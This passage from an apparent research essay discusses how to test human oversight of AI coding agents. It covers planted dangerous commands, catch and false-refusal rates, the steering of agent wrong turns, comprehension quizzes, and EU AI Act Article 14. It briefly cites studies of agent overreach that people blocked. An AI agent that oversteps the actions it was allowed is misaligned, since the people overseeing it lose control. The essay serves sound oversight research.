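A reviewer can also have a good d′ and still miss most dangerous requests. Ben refused one of ten dangerous requests and two of 930 fine ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.57, higher than the score for the plainest prompt. Ben can tell the two kinds apart to some extent but hardly ever refuses. Researchers should therefore report the miss rate and the false refusal rate alongside d′.

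### How many dangers and how many people

A short test with no misses proves little. If a checkpoint misses 1% of dangers, the chance that it catches 300 planted dangers in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Catching all 300 is therefore good evidence that the miss rate is below about 1%, while catching all of 30 only rules out rates above about 10%. The 300 dangers also have to differ enough to count as separate tests. Showing the same delete command to 300 people only tests whether people recognise that command.

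At one planted danger per 100 prompts, a test with 300 dangers requires 30,000 prompts. That is practical for an automatic check, which can run through recorded sessions overnight. Testing people would take 600 sessions of 50 prompts each.

Comparing two designs takes fewer dangers if the difference is large. Suppose one prompt lets people catch 14% of dangers, close to what Anthropic's testers managed, and another lets them catch 24%. With one danger per person, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level if the number of people in each group is about

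n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.14 × 0.86 + 0.24 × 0.76) / 0.10² ≈ 240

or 250 with a small allowance for people who drop out. If the better prompt raised the catch rate only to 19%, each group would need about 860. Giving each person several dangers would reduce these numbers, but people who have noticed one planted danger will start looking for the next.

Scoring individual users is much harder. Buser and colleagues found that a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, required about 100 inserted threats per screener. Experts recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. If agent users were similar, someone who answered 50 prompts a day, with one planted danger in every 100, would need 200 working days to reach 0.7. A company could use planted dangers to choose a prompt design, but not to decide which of its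 programmers to trust.

### Catching wrong turns early

A steering test needs a record of what the user wanted before the agent started. People can talk themselves into liking whatever the agent produced, so asking them afterwards isn't enough. The user could write down the goal and the choices they care about, such as archiving files instead of deleting them. The tester would then have the agent harmlessly depart from one of those choices, for example by sorting the test files by age when the user asked for sorting by project.

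In *Position*, Wang and colleagues propose two relevant scores. One compares the agent's interpretation of the task with what the user meant. The other compares the agent's actions after a correction with the change the user wanted. Both mainly test the agent, so a test of the checkpoint also has to measure whether the user noticed the mistake, how long the correction took and how much work the agent had to redo.

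The share of wrong turns caught is too crude a measure on its own, because it counts late and early corrections equally, even though more work is wasted before a late one. Average delay can also mislead if it covers only the wrong turns that people caught. Suppose Ana catches two of ten wrong turns, each after one minute, while Ben catches eight, each after five minutes. Ana's average delay is then a fifth of Ben's. But if every uncaught wrong turn continues for 20 minutes, until the task ends, the averages over all ten are 16.2 minutes for Ana and eight for Ben.

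The test should also count the time lost when a user redirects an agent that was already on course, because constant interruptions would otherwise produce an excellent score. Yan similarly measured how much of the required work went ahead as well as how much overreach people blocked. Completion stayed high in all three groups, so refusing everything does not explain why people who approved each action blocked more overreach.

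Finally, the planted cases have to separate danger from wrong turns. If a user refuses to delete the test folder because they would rather archive it, a simple count of refusals would include them among the users who spotted the danger, even though they never noticed it. Some dangerous requests should therefore match exactly what the user asked for, such as deleting the right folder when nobody has mentioned that it holds the only copy of some files, and some wrong turns should be completely safe. For cases that are both dangerous and wrong turns, it would help to ask users why they refused, but only after the session, because the question itself would make them think about danger.

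### Questions without the screen

The psychologist and engineer Mica Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to test how well pilots understand what is happening around them. A researcher freezes a flight simulation at a moment the pilot can't predict and blanks the displays, so the pilot has to answer questions from what they already know. The questions cover what is there (such as the position of other aircraft), what it means, and what will happen next.

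A tester could freeze an agent session in the same way, hide the code and the log, and ask:

- Which folders has the agent changed so far?
- Why did it choose those files?
- Which tests would fail if someone moved the archive?

The tester can check an answer to the last question by moving the archive and running the tests, so the answer is a prediction rather than a matter of opinion.

Writing such questions is difficult because everyone's finished work differs. Balepur and colleagues had a language model write the questions for each student's own program. To check that the wording didn't give the answers away, they gave 12 recognition questions to two students who had never seen the code. The students got 38% right, below the 50% expected from guessing. A tester should also adjust the scores for guessing. On the question with two snippets, agent users scored 59% and chatbot users scored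 96%. On a scale where guessing scores zero and a perfect answer scores 100%, those scores become 18% and 92%.

Hiding the material can make the test unfair, since programmers can normally look things up. Remembering a function's name matters less than knowing where to look when the function breaks. An extension task tests this more directly, because the user has to change the finished work with the files open but without the agent's help. However, users who start with better code have an easier task. Researchers can avoid this by having everyone extend a part of the program that the agent built identically in every session.

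Both kinds of test need to be a surprise, because people who expect questions will study the agent's work more closely than usual. A tester therefore gets only one natural measurement from each person, and freezing the session halfway would warn participants about the questions at the end. Most participants should be questioned only once, after the work is finished, with a smaller group tested partway through.

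Testers should also ask how sure people are, because people are unlikely to recheck mistakes they made confidently. Hossain and colleagues used the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome (one if they were right, zero if not), so lower is better. The score fell from 0.210 with the plainest prompt to 0.143 with the fullest, mostly because people were right more often. If everyone had always stated a confidence equal to their group's accuracy, the score would have fallen almost as much, from 0.217 to 0.155. The fullest prompt therefore seems to have done little to help people recognise which of their own decisions were wrong.

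### One combined prompt against separate checks

No published experiment seems to have compared a combined checkpoint with separate checks while giving people the same total time and measuring how well each approach serves safety, steering and understanding. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run. Each participant would supervise a simulated coding agent through the same task, with 50 commands to approve and 15 minutes of reviewing time.

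| | Combined checkpoint | Separate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | No separate review | 4 minutes to approve or change it |
| 50 commands | 18 seconds each, to judge danger and direction and follow the work | 9 seconds each, to judge danger only |
| Finished work | No separate review | 3.5 minutes on a guided account |
| Total | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

Both groups should see the same facts, so the plan and the account of the work should be spread across the combined group's prompts. Otherwise the experiment would test the effect of extra information. Both groups should also see all 50 commands. If software picked out the risky ones for only the separate group, any improvement might come from the software.

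In the table, people who judge only danger have half as long for each command, and nobody knows whether a narrower question makes up for the lost time. Separate checks could easily do worse on safety under these conditions, even if they do better on steering and comprehension.

One of the 50 commands would be dangerous, and the agent would take three harmless wrong turns. The simulation would need prepared responses to the corrections people are likely to make, so that steering changed what the agent did next. At the end, everyone would answer questions without looking at the code and then extend the program.

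A third group should get the combined prompt with one added line, such as "Does anyone else need these files?" *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists forcing people to respond more slowly among the remedies that failed, so extra time alone may not help. But Braz and colleagues found that telling code reviewers to look for security faults helped a great deal. If the third group caught as many dangers as the group with separate checks, a reminder would be enough and the company could keep a single checkpoint.

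If the tests for the three purposes are independent and each uses the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one shows a false difference is about 14%. Dividing the threshold by three lowers that chance to about 5% but raises the number of people needed per group from about 240 to 320. Three groups would then need about 960 people, fewer than Anthropic recruited for its experiment with planted commands.

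The researchers should publish the three results separately and decide beforehand how large a loss in steering or comprehension would outweigh a gain in safety. A single total would repeat the problem with Ana's and Ben's approval rates. They should also run a version without time limits. Given the choice, people might click through the combined prompt in three seconds and skip the guided account, in which case the researchers could infer little about ordinary use from the equal-time result.

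A session of an hour or two couldn't show whether a danger-only prompt still worked after a month of harmless commands, or whether people still understood the program when they came back to repair it. Answering both questions would take a longer trial in real workplaces, with planted dangers rare enough that people didn't come to expect them.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law already lists several of these abilities separately. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

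- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

The first three items are mostly about comprehension. Overriding an output resembles steering, and stopping the system is closest to preventing harm. The items match these purposes only loosely, because the article's stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An agent that sorts files the wrong way without causing harm would be a steering failure, but not the kind the article is mainly meant to prevent.

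The article lists the abilities separately, but a company doesn't have to build a separate control for each. One screen with a clear explanation, an override and a stop button might provide most of them. The article also doesn't set a catch rate or prescribe a test, so a company could show that its stop button works without showing that anyone would know when to press it. Planted dangers would test whether people know.

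The article requires separate human checks in only one case. Before anyone acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must verify it separately. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where the law considers this disproportionate. Having more than one person answer the same question guards against one person's mistake, but the rule does not separate the different questions that each person has to answer.

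None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to those that fall under EU product safety laws. An ordinary coding agent that tidies test data would usually be in neither group.
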